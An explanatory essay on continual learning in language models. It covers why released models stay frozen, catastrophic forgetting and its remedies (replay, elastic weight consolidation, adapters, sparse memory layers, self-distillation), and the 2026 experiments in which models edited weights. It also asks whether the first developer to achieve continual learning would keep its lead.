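# Continual learning in deployed AI models, and whether the first developer to achieve it would keep its lead

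## What continual learning means, and why released models do not do it

Continual learning is the ability to gain new knowledge and skills from a stream of experience over time without losing old ones. People do this all their lives. In *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues trace the goal of building machines that can do it back to early expert systems, whose builders wanted to add knowledge piece by piece. The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini largely lack this ability. Once developers have trained and released them, the models stay the same, even when users show them new information or correct their mistakes. Some observers expect the first developer to achieve continual learning to pull permanently ahead of its rivals.

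### How developers make a model and then freeze it

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that governs how strongly one unit influences another. The weights hold what the model has learned. When a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", it computes the word by arithmetic over billions of weights rather than looking it up in a table. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 explainer in the AI news publication Transformer, describes learning in the strict sense as just this changing of the weights.

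Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large amount of text, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more probable. Post-training then makes the model more usable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people judge the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers also train models on tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that must pass tests.

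After training, the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its pretraining text ends. GPT-5 has a cutoff of September 2024 and came out in August 2025, so its pretraining text was already most of a year out of date at release. A search tool can fetch later news for the model, but this doesn't change the weights. Telling the model that it did a good job doesn't change them either, though the developer may collect such feedback to train a successor. Some months later, the developer releases a new version with a later cutoff, and the cycle repeats.

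### What a user can teach a frozen model

A frozen model can still adapt within a session because it uses its context window, the text it can take into account at once, as well as its weights. This text includes its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. For example, someone who pastes in a forty-page lease can ask what clause 12 means and get a sensible answer, but the model will no longer have the lease in a new session the next morning.

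In in-context learning, a model adapts to what is in its context window without any change to its weights. A model shown three customer complaints, each sorted into a company's own categories, will usually sort a fourth the same way. OpenAI demonstrated this with GPT-3 in 2020, and developers have since expanded the window to a million tokens or more. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million, equivalent to some 25 novels according to Transformer.

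Fine-tuning does change weights, because it trains an already trained model further on new data. A company with ten thousand old support replies can fine-tune a model on them so that it answers in the company's style. Often the training changes only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original. Either way, fine-tuning is a batch job. Someone has to collect the examples, run the training and check the result, and the new model's weights are then frozen too.

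Continual learning came to wide notice through the question of whether all this amounts to teaching. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) took up the question that June in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools that used language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs, but was more bothered that they didn't improve. A human editor who starts out mediocre notices what the audience likes and what the boss keeps changing, and is good after six months. Users can't coach a model this way. They can rewrite the prompt, but in Patel's experience this produced nothing close to the improvement he saw in his staff.

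Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by having a student try once and leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student, who has never touched the instrument, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody learns to play this way, however good the notes become. Patel did see models adapt within a session. Four paragraphs into an essay, after he had rewritten the model's bad drafts himself, its suggestions became useful, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. Summaries did not reliably preserve what a model had learned either. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses long sessions into a summary, and afterwards it would undo an improvement that he and the model had worked out together, because the summary had left out the reason for it. He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter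 of white-collar employment would disappear.

The saxophone example favours Patel's argument because playing the saxophone is a bodily skill that text conveys badly, and the students are complete beginners, whereas a pretrained model already knows a good deal about most office work. Patel partly concedes this for software, where so much of the relevant experience is already text. In a comment on Patel's essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt also doubted the diagnosis. He thought that simple fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would probably fix the podcast tasks, and that no one had yet turned it into an easy feature. In autonomous programming, he saw models failing mostly for other reasons, such as confusion. He agreed that models learn less from each example than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but he thought these were differences of degree and were already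 shrinking.

Patel's evidence was also one person's experience with the models of early 2025, and the five-out-of-ten figure is surely out of date. The structural complaint is less dated, since an October 2026 opinion column in Mint, *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, still describes models whose weights stay fixed after release, whatever documents or preferences users give them.

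### Why developers do not leave training switched on

The obvious remedy would be to keep updating the weights after release. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*. They trained a small network on seventeen addition problems involving the number one until it got them all right, then on seventeen involving the number two. After one round of training on the twos, it could no longer answer the ones properly. In a second experiment, modeled on an older study of human memory, they trained a network on two lists of paired items, one after the other. After learning the second list, people in the older study still got about half of the first list right, while the network got almost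 none. In 1990 Roger Ratcliff found the same abrupt loss in models of recognition memory, in large networks as well as small ones, and adding units did not help. In 1995 James McClelland and colleagues proposed that brains avoid the problem because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and the neocortex absorbs them slowly. Engineers borrowed that idea and tried others, including rehearsing old material alongside new and, from 2017, protecting the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. None of this settled the matter, though not everyone considers it hard. On Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode, Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He has an interest in the question because he co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously.

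Researchers call the underlying problem the stability-plasticity dilemma. A network must be plastic, or changeable enough to learn new tasks. But the same weights serve many purposes at once, and *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2017) explains that large changes to them disrupt what the network represented before. Keeping the weights steady preserves the old tasks but lets the network learn little that is new. A lookup table is an extreme case of stability. New entries never damage old ones, but the table cannot generalise to a case it does not contain, whereas neural networks generalise well but are less stable.

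When that paper appeared, the most effective remedy for forgetting was also the crudest, retraining from scratch on the old and new data together. *Continual Lifelong Learning with Neural Networks* (2018) says this addresses forgetting but is very inefficient and hinders learning in real time. Developers of language models can use less computation by continuing to train from existing weights and mixing some old data with the new. An article in *Transformer* describes this method, though it also overstates the difficulty by claiming that updating a model means retraining it on everything it has already learned plus the new material. Developers still do this mixing before release and under supervision.

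Freezing a model also lets a developer test it and know that customers will get the version it tested. If every piece of user feedback altered the weights, malicious users could steer the model towards racism, for example, and well-meaning users might gradually undo its original training. Three decades of trouble with models forgetting what they learned earlier suggest that safety is not the only concern keeping developers from releasing models that learn in use, though the Mint columnist guesses that it probably is.

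### Three things that go by the same name

People disagree about whether AI systems already learn continually, partly because they mean different things by the term. Bell and colleagues define it broadly, as acquiring, retaining and refining knowledge over time, and a definition that broad covers at least three arrangements that work quite differently.

Developers periodically retrain their models, so from the outside the product appears to learn. This year's version can answer questions about last year's events and no longer has some of the previous version's faults. But the developer chooses the training data and when to retrain, and a correction that a user makes one day has no effect the next day.

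Another is external memory: notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context window. If Claude seems to recall that a user prefers metric units, it is because software stored the preference in a separate database and added it to the context. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, an essay from August 2026, holds that current continual learning consists entirely of large collections of text files that software is meant to insert into the context at the right moment. The software sometimes inserts them at the wrong moment, as in the essay's example of Claude tying a question about fruit flies to the user's job search.

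In the narrowest sense, continual learning means that use changes a model's weights, so the model itself is different and has no notes to reread. Patel defined the term this way in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* in June 2026. He estimates that serving users takes 30 to 50 per cent of a developer's computing power. He thinks it a waste that hardly any of this work improves the model, because developers can learn only from real use what customers want done and where the model tends to go wrong.

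The line between continual learning and periodic retraining is not sharp. According to a comment beneath Patel's 2025 essay, developers in the scenario *AI 2027* add a fine-tuning run every week and later every day, with more and more of the data coming from the model's own work. A daily run doesn't require a new kind of network, and it would count as learning from use if the data came from that use and the delay before training was short. Cursor Tab, which suggests the next edit in a code editor, already keeps training on which suggestions programmers accept, over more than 400 million requests a day by Patel's figure. So at least one released model does change through use, though it learns only a single narrow task.

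### Learning for everyone, and learning for one customer

Cursor Tab is an example of pooled learning, in which lessons from many users' sessions go into one model that serves everyone. The edits one programmer accepts improve the suggestions that others get. Customer-specific learning improves the model for one customer only. The Mint column describes a hypothetical law firm whose model adjusts its weights to every opinion the firm writes and every correction a partner makes to an associate's draft, until it reflects the judgement of the firm's best lawyers. Other firms would not benefit from what the model learned, and the first firm would presumably insist on keeping it that way.

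Learning from one customer and pooling what many users teach pose different technical difficulties. A single customer produces little data, and training needs a lot. Models are far better at picking things up from their context window, and Patel illustrates the gap with Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The capacity of its weights, spread over the 15 trillion tokens of its training text, comes to about 0.075 bits per token. A token in the context window takes up 320 kilobytes of working memory, some 35 million times as much. This is why a model can quote a lease in its context window but would retain only a faint trace of one in its training text, and why keeping a company's whole history in the window would take so much memory. Pooling gets around the shortage of data when all the users are in effect teaching the model the same thing, but it is harder when they are teaching it different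 things. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, Patel allows that merging many separately updated copies into one main model may be more difficult than updating one user's weights, and expects developers to solve it "in due time".

The two kinds of learning have different commercial effects. Pooled learning improves the product even for people who have never used it, so it can win new customers and widen a gap in quality, but it gives existing customers no reason to stay once a rival's model is as good. Customer-specific learning makes switching harder, because a customer who leaves has to train a replacement from nothing, but new customers don't benefit from what a supplier has learned about others. A developer could therefore have a strong hold on its existing customers without a growing lead over its rivals.

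### The claim about the first mover

The claim is that the developer with the best model attracts the most use, especially difficult and valuable use. If the model learns from that use, it improves and attracts still more. The first developer to start this loop would therefore see its lead grow by itself. In *Satya Nadella*, Patel put a version of this claim to Microsoft's chief executive in November 2025. Nadella granted that a single model which saw all the data and learned continuously would mean "game set match", but denied that any model was close to that position.

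Whether Nadella is right depends on several technical and commercial questions. The technical ones are whether a model can learn from use without losing older abilities or becoming unsafe, whether lessons from thousands of different workplaces can go into one set of weights, and how much a model can learn from the millionth session that it didn't learn from the first thousand. Companies would also have to let a supplier train on their work, and it is not clear that they will, or how much they would lose by leaving that supplier later. Rivals may need only a few months to find the same method or to copy what the leader's model has learned.

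## How new training overwrites old knowledge, and how to limit it

### Forgetting in a model with two weights

Catastrophic forgetting does not require a large network. It already happens in a model with two inputs and two weights:

y = w1·x1 + w2·x2

The model multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. Suppose both weights start at 0, and task A is to output 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). Training changes each weight in proportion to the error (the target minus the output) multiplied by that weight's input. Both inputs are 1, so the weights rise equally until each reaches 1 and the output is 1 + 1 = 2.

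Task B is to output 3 when the inputs are (1, 0). With the weights at (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 2 too low. The second input is 0, so the second weight doesn't affect the output, and training doesn't change it. Training instead raises the first weight from 1 to 3. The model now gets task B right, but on task A it outputs 3 + 1 = 4, twice the target.

The model could have handled both tasks. With weights of (3, −1), it would output 2 on task A and 3 on task B. Training on task B alone can't reach these weights, because the second weight doesn't affect the output on task B.

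Replay, which means training on old examples alongside new ones, moves the weights toward (3, −1), which solves both tasks. Starting from (3, 1), an example of task A gives 4, which is 2 too high, and correcting the error lowers both weights by 1, to (2, 0). The output for task B is now 1 too low, so the next correction brings the first weight back to 3. A second round leaves the weights at (3, −0.5), and a third at (3, −0.75). Each round halves the remaining distance to (3, −1).

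### Protecting the weights that matter

Replay requires the developer to keep old examples. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed a method that does without them, elastic weight consolidation. When the network has learned the old task, the method records the value of every weight and estimates how much the old task depends on it. During training on the new task, it adds a penalty to the error:

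Σ (λ/2)·F_i·(θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i and θ_i* is its value after training on the old task. F_i, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's output on the old task is to that weight, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that matter more to the old task.

In the two-weight model, both inputs of task A are 1, so both weights matter equally and both F_i are 1. With λ = 1, and half the squared error as the measure of error on task B, training minimises

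½(w1 − 3)² + ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w2 − 1)²

The second weight stays at 1. Task B pulls the first weight towards 3 and the penalty pulls it towards 1 with equal force, so it settles at 2. At (2, 1) the model outputs 3 on task A, where the target is 2, and 2 on task B, where the target is 3, so it misses each by 1. Changing λ shifts error from one task to the other, but the two misses always add up to 2.

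The method fails here because it penalizes changes to each weight separately, but task A fixes only the sum of the weights. The first weight can rise by any amount if the second falls by the same amount. Yet the penalty is 4 for the harmless move from (1, 1) to (3, −1) and only 2 for the harmful move to (3, 1). A fuller version of the method would also record how pairs of weights act together, and in this example it would lead to (3, −1). But a network with a billion weights would need about a billion billion entries to record these pairs, which is why Kirkpatrick and colleagues kept only one number per weight. Even so, a single network that learned a series of Atari games kept much more of its earlier skill with the penalty than without it, though it did not perform as well as separate networks trained on one game each.

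### Replay and adapters in language models

Replay works well on language models when the developer has the old data. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues tested it in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024). They continued training a model with 10 billion weights on a new collection of English text, with old text making up 5 per cent of the mix. They also raised the size of the training steps again and then lowered it. The model performed about as well as one retrained from scratch on both collections. They used 25 per cent old text for a smaller model that moved from English to German, because the new text was less like the old.

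Rehearsing old training data suits an occasional large update better than a constant trickle of small ones. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) objects that the amount to rehearse grows with the model's experience. Rehearsing a commercial model's pretraining text alone may not preserve its ability to follow instructions, so the developer needs a suitable mixture of data from every stage of training.

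An adapter limits the change instead. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps an original weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two thin, trainable matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, the thin ones might measure 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, so training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This limits the adapter's change to eight directions. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, so no knowledge is permanently lost.

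While the adapter is attached, however, it also affects answers to unrelated questions. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues, LoRA prevented only a little of the forgetting that full fine-tuning caused. They also cite an earlier finding that models trained with LoRA forget less but learn less, and point out that so few extra weights can hold only limited new knowledge. A developer can train a separate adapter for each task so that none overwrites another, but then the system has to choose the right adapter for each request, and training one adapter doesn't improve the others.

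### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Forgetting also depends on where the training answers come from. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model the same task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, an automatic check marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely.

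The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with three billion weights, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained a robot model with seven billion weights to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as common sense, general knowledge and programming. Training settings affect how much a model learns and forgets, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could each reach. With reinforcement learning, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed as the model improved at the new task. Supervised fine-tuning achieved similar gains only with substantial forgetting. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with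 a steep drop on the old benchmarks.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced the difference to many tasks having more than one correct answer. In their toy example, a small network is shown a handwritten digit and is right if it outputs any digit of the same parity, so "2" is a correct response to a picture of a 4. Suppose the network at first gives "4" a probability of 60 per cent, "2" a probability of 10 per cent, and odd digits the remaining 30 per cent. Training only on the network's correct samples raises "4" to about 86 per cent and "2" to about 14 per cent. A supervised data set might instead label all such pictures "2", which is equally correct but reverses the network's original ranking of the two answers.

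The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, as an average of the logarithms of their ratios. Measured from the starting probabilities in this example, it is about 0.36 for the first outcome and 2.3 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much the model forgot of the old tasks. Their toy network had also learned to recognise pictures of clothing, and a simple curve based on the divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in how much of that ability the network lost. In the language models, such a curve explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

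They then worked out which labels would solve the parity task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so limiting forgetting does not require reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning does well because it samples from the model's own answers, which keeps the training close to what the model already does. They also tested whether it does well because it learns from wrong answers too. A version that ignored wrong answers preserved old abilities about as well, while a method that used wrong answers from another model caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

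Changes in the weights predicted forgetting less well. A measure that weights each change by its Fisher information, much as elastic weight consolidation does, explained 58 per cent of the variation in the toy network. The two-weight model shows how such a measure can mislead, since the move from (1, 1) to (3, −1) is longer than the move to (3, 1) yet causes no forgetting. Divergence on the new task can also mislead, because both solutions output exactly 3 on task B, so no measurement on that task could reveal that (3, 1) has ruined task A. Shenfeld and colleagues observed the link between divergence and forgetting in their experiments, but they say that they cannot yet explain its mechanism and do not know whether it holds in the largest models.

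On-policy learning is also limited in a deployed model because it can strengthen only answers the model already gives some of the time. A model that has never seen the name of a company's new product is very unlikely to produce it by chance, so there will be no correct answer to reward. Self-distillation is meant to get around this by first showing the model the missing information.

### Storing new facts in a few memory slots

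Another way to add facts is to store them in separate weights. In the two-weight model, performance on task A fell because both tasks used the first weight. Suppose the model has a third input, which is 1 on task B and 0 on task A. If training freezes the first two weights at (1, 1) and changes only the third, that weight rises to 2. The model then outputs 1 + 2 = 3 on task B and still outputs 2 on task A.

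Lin and colleagues applied this idea to a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They replaced part of one of its 22 layers with a memory layer, a table of a million trainable slots. For each token, the model runs four parallel lookups, each finding the 32 slots that best match what the model is processing, and blends their contents. Each piece of text therefore uses only a tiny part of the table.

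That was not enough to stop the forgetting. When they trained every slot that the new text used, the model still lost old abilities, presumably because some of the slots served general purposes such as grammar. They therefore gave each slot a score, borrowing a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

(share of the new batch's lookups that go to the slot) × log(1001 / (n + 1))

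Here n is how many of 1,000 batches of ordinary pretraining text use the slot. A slot that all 1,000 use scores zero however often the new text uses it, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. For a slot that only nine use, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes the highest-scoring slots and leaves the rest of the model as it was.

In the first test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with each training batch made up of paraphrases of a single fact. Lin and colleagues then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, some of which it could answer before this training.

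| Training method | Fall in the NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

With the sparse method, the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the others. In a second test, the model trained on 1,824 Wikipedia passages in order. All three methods did equally well on questions about the passages, but the sparse method again caused much less forgetting.

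The comparison slightly overstates the sparse method's advantage. Lin and colleagues used the best training algorithm they found for each method, and plain gradient descent reduced forgetting for sparse updates but brought no similar benefit to full fine-tuning or LoRA. The sparse method still did better when all three used the same algorithm. The researchers did not compare it with replay, the strongest older remedy, which they consider too inefficient to scale. Both tests also involved learning facts. It's less clear that a few hundred slots could hold a skill such as writing a good contract, because learning it probably changes how a model handles many kinds of text.

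Changing only a few weights may not be the reason a model forgets less. Other researchers had observed that reinforcement learning changes few weights, which might have explained why models trained this way forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the small number of changes to rounding. In the coarse number format common in training, many small changes disappear. When they repeated the training in a finer format, the changes were no longer limited to a few weights, but the model performed the same. In the memory layer, the choice of which slots to change seems to matter. When Lin and colleagues trained the same number of slots but chose them only by how often the new text used them, the model learned about as much and forgot more.

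Lin and colleagues trained their model with the memory layer in place, so a developer with an existing model also needs a way to add one afterwards. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports adding memory layers to pretrained models. Sparse updates again caused little forgetting, whereas full fine-tuning led to little learning and badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A second way of choosing slots, based on KL divergence, preserved more existing knowledge when the new material gave a weak signal, but the balance between learning and retention varied by task.

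### When a network stops being able to learn

A network that keeps its old knowledge can still fail at continual learning if it can no longer learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this failure in 2024 in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained a network to tell apart two categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, then trained it on another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. They tested how well it learned the current pair, not whether it remembered earlier ones. In one set of runs, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early pair to 77 per cent on the two-thousandth, about what a simple linear model achieves. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

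One cause is the build-up of dead units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. If training makes this sum negative for every example, small changes to the unit's weights don't affect its output, so the error gives no information about how to adjust them and they stop changing. Dohare and colleagues also found that weights grew larger over time and units became less varied. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, regularly resets a very small share of the least useful units to random values, which allowed the network to keep learning.

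Remedies for the two failures can work against each other. Resetting a unit erases whatever it still held, and if elastic weight consolidation adds new constraints after every task, fewer and fewer weights remain free to change. It is uncertain how soon this would affect a large language model. The networks in these experiments were much smaller and started from random weights. A pretrained language model has far more units to spare, but if it learned from every working day, it would also go through far more updates than a model that its developer fine-tunes a few times.

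### Models that edit weights directly

In November 2026 two groups reported changing a model's weights without training, by having a language model inspect the weights and write new values for some of them.

In a blog post published on 2 November, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often repeated itself on mathematics problems until it reached its output limit. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, 85 of the model's first 96 test answers reached that limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could run code and use up to 50 forward passes, in which the small model answered practice problems without any training. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers were adding to the model's internal signals, and weakened it by changing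 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total.

The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent, and the share of answers that it failed to finish fell from 93 to 33.1 per cent. Its score on a test of following instructions also rose, from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent, so the edit had not weakened that ability. But Astra probably hadn't taught it any mathematics. When Takehi and colleagues tried the same thing on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely gets stuck, its score rose from 6.8 to 7.7 per cent at best. They concluded that such edits can remove an obstacle to an ability that a model already has, but don't necessarily create a new ability.

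The edited models were also thousands of times smaller than Astra. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could do this only because its training had included earlier experiments in which people made such edits. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) says that a model with tools may find a successful edit by search, without understanding the network.

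Later that month, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) described a model that edited itself. The researchers gave a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5 its own graded answers to practice problems and a programming environment in which it could read and change a copy of its weights. They blocked all ordinary training. The model could run itself 20 times per session, for example to compare its edited and original versions on the same problems. In the main set of eight sessions, software then tested the edit on problems hidden from the model, and the model chose whether to submit it.

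The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. The best edit from the other three raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 new problems, each answered eight times. It added 0.5 to one setting, the time-step bias, in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then reached the length limit. As in the MIT experiment, the model mostly became better at finishing its answers. In an earlier session with a shorter limit, 80.5 per cent of its answers had reached that limit, but 96 per cent of those it completed were correct.

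Fan and colleagues say that accuracy "only rises" over the eight sessions, but the gains did not build on one another as they would in continual learning. Every session began from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the last. Three unrelated edits would show steadily rising accuracy one time in six by chance. The results also come from a single family of models, tested on mathematics. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and the versions with 4 and 9 billion made edits that broke them. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by an automated newsroom, reported finding no independent replication as of 26 November.

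*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) reports a related experiment in which an agent edited itself and made a lasting improvement in how it acted in simulated environments, though again only the version with 27 billion weights managed this. Editing language models is still unreliable in general. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tested leading models on 42 tasks that involved reading, repairing or writing weights. The models could write small networks that controlled simple systems, but they could not yet repair language models dependably or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

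Adding an ability without disturbing the others would be more relevant to continual learning. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), the programming agent Claude Code wrote new units into a small open model, behind gates that open only for a particular kind of input. On unrelated text, the model's computations were exactly the same as before, so it forgot nothing there. In all ten official sessions, the agent wrote an addition routine that was always right on numbers of up to 30 digits, although it could test the model only on numbers of up to 12 digits. This is the same approach as the toy model's third input, on a larger scale. It works for addition because the agent can state the full rule, but much of what an employee learns on the job has no such rule.

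Networks written in this way may also be hard to train further. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) describes networks that language models wrote to play unpublished games, using the games' rules. The networks played well on new levels, but a single ordinary step of reinforcement learning removed most of one network's success. The next round of training might therefore erase a skill that a developer had written into a model by hand.

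## How a model could learn from its own use

The methods for limiting forgetting start from prepared material, such as questions with answers or tasks with an automatic check, which ordinary use doesn't provide. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter, reads the draft, and then complains that it is too stiff, fixes it by hand, or closes the window. The complaint doesn't include the letter the user wanted, and the developer may never see the corrected version. If the user closes the window without comment, the letter could have been perfect or the user could have given up. The same situation also won't recur, because the user's next letter will be for a different job.

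### Why training on checkable tasks does not carry over

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method for checkable tasks, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If a program earns 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, and two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25. Training then strengthens each pass by 0.75 and weakens each failure by 0.25. A deployed model gets only one attempt at each task, so the average equals that attempt's reward, the difference is always zero, and the model learns nothing. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) excludes GRPO from its experiments for this reason. Other methods can learn from single attempts, but they still need a reward for each one.

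Patel argues that a task has to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that a developer can reset it and run it thousands of times in parallel. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from Amazon, yet models have improved more slowly at using websites than at programming, partly, he says, because Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying the same checkout. Developers can build replicas of such sites, and coding models may soon do it cheaply. It is harder to train a model this way on a lawsuit or an election campaign, because the result arrives after months and doesn't show which of a hundred decisions made the difference. Developers are betting that a model with enough practice on resettable tasks will learn everything else within a session, which Patel considers an open question.

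### Turning a reply into a training signal

Models are already good at using feedback while it is in the context window. If a user says a letter is too stiff, the model will usually write a looser one. Self-distillation uses this ability to change the weights. The same model serves as both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher's context includes the user's reply.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no (the request, x). The model answers "YES, water is wet" (the answer, y), and the user objects that the answer should have been only yes or no (the objection, o).

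Software now builds a second prompt that contains both x and o, with a note that o is a future message to use as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer to this prompt. It goes through the old answer y token by token, and at each position it computes how probable every possible next token would have been if it had known about o. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model, given x alone, moves towards those probabilities. The quantity to minimise is

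L = Σ_t KL( p(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p(· | x, o, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the answer before position t, and the KL divergence between two sets of probabilities p and q is the sum of p(v)·log(p(v)/q(v)) over all possible tokens v. Training treats the second set, the teacher's, as fixed. Otherwise the model could also close the gap by learning to ignore feedback.

Take the position just after "YES", and suppose for simplicity that only two things can follow, a comma or the end of the answer. With invented numbers, the model that has seen only x gives the comma a probability of 0.8 and the end 0.2. With the objection in view, it gives the comma 0.1 and the end 0.9. The divergence at this position is

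0.8·ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.9) = 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

Training makes the comma less likely and stopping more likely. If the student gives each a probability of 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.51, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. The teacher and student would probably agree on the word "YES", so little changes there. A single low score for the whole answer would have penalized "YES" as much as it penalized the words that annoyed the user.

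When the next user asks for yes or no, the model is now more likely to stop after one word, before the user has objected. It can now infer from the request (x) what it previously needed the objection (o) to learn.

This differs from training the model to reproduce the transcript. As Patel points out, people don't get better at a job by memorising each day word for word. Because the model wrote the answer itself, the training is on-policy, which tends to limit forgetting. One weakness is that the teacher's predictions are less useful after a mistake it would have avoided, because the rest of the answer follows from that mistake. Patel mentions a possible fix in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the mistake onwards.

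### What self-distillation has achieved

The idea works well when the teacher gets expert examples instead of user replies. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use and medical reasoning, showing the teacher a worked example for each question. On tool use, the model got 42 per cent right unaided and 100 per cent with the example in view, so the model with the example could serve as a teacher for the model without it. When the researchers trained one model on the three skills in turn, it kept the earlier skills while learning the later ones. With supervised fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated once training moved on to the next.

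They also tested new facts, using Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's knowledge cutoff. Some questions were directly about the articles, and others were indirect, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
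| Supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Model with the right article in its context | 91% | 100% |

After self-distillation, the model did nearly as well from memory as with the article in its context window. The articles totaled only about 200,000 tokens, though, and the fine-tuning data the researchers generated from them was about five times as long.

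The teacher is only as good as the model's in-context learning. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-weight model, but it did four points better with 7 billion weights and seven points better with 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for much larger models. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. Some trained models also copied the teacher by beginning answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when there was no text. Shenfeld and colleagues had difficulty making larger changes, such as getting a model that answers immediately to reason step by step first. The models also still lost some of their older abilities.

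It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from better learning rather than better retention. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a theoretical analysis, finds little difference between self-distillation and supervised fine-tuning on a single task. *iSDFT* (2026) questions how closely the student should follow the teacher. The standard method trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities fully, which favours new learning most. In the example about water, training would move the comma's probability all the way to 0.1, which would be a mistake if most people who ask such questions like a short explanation.

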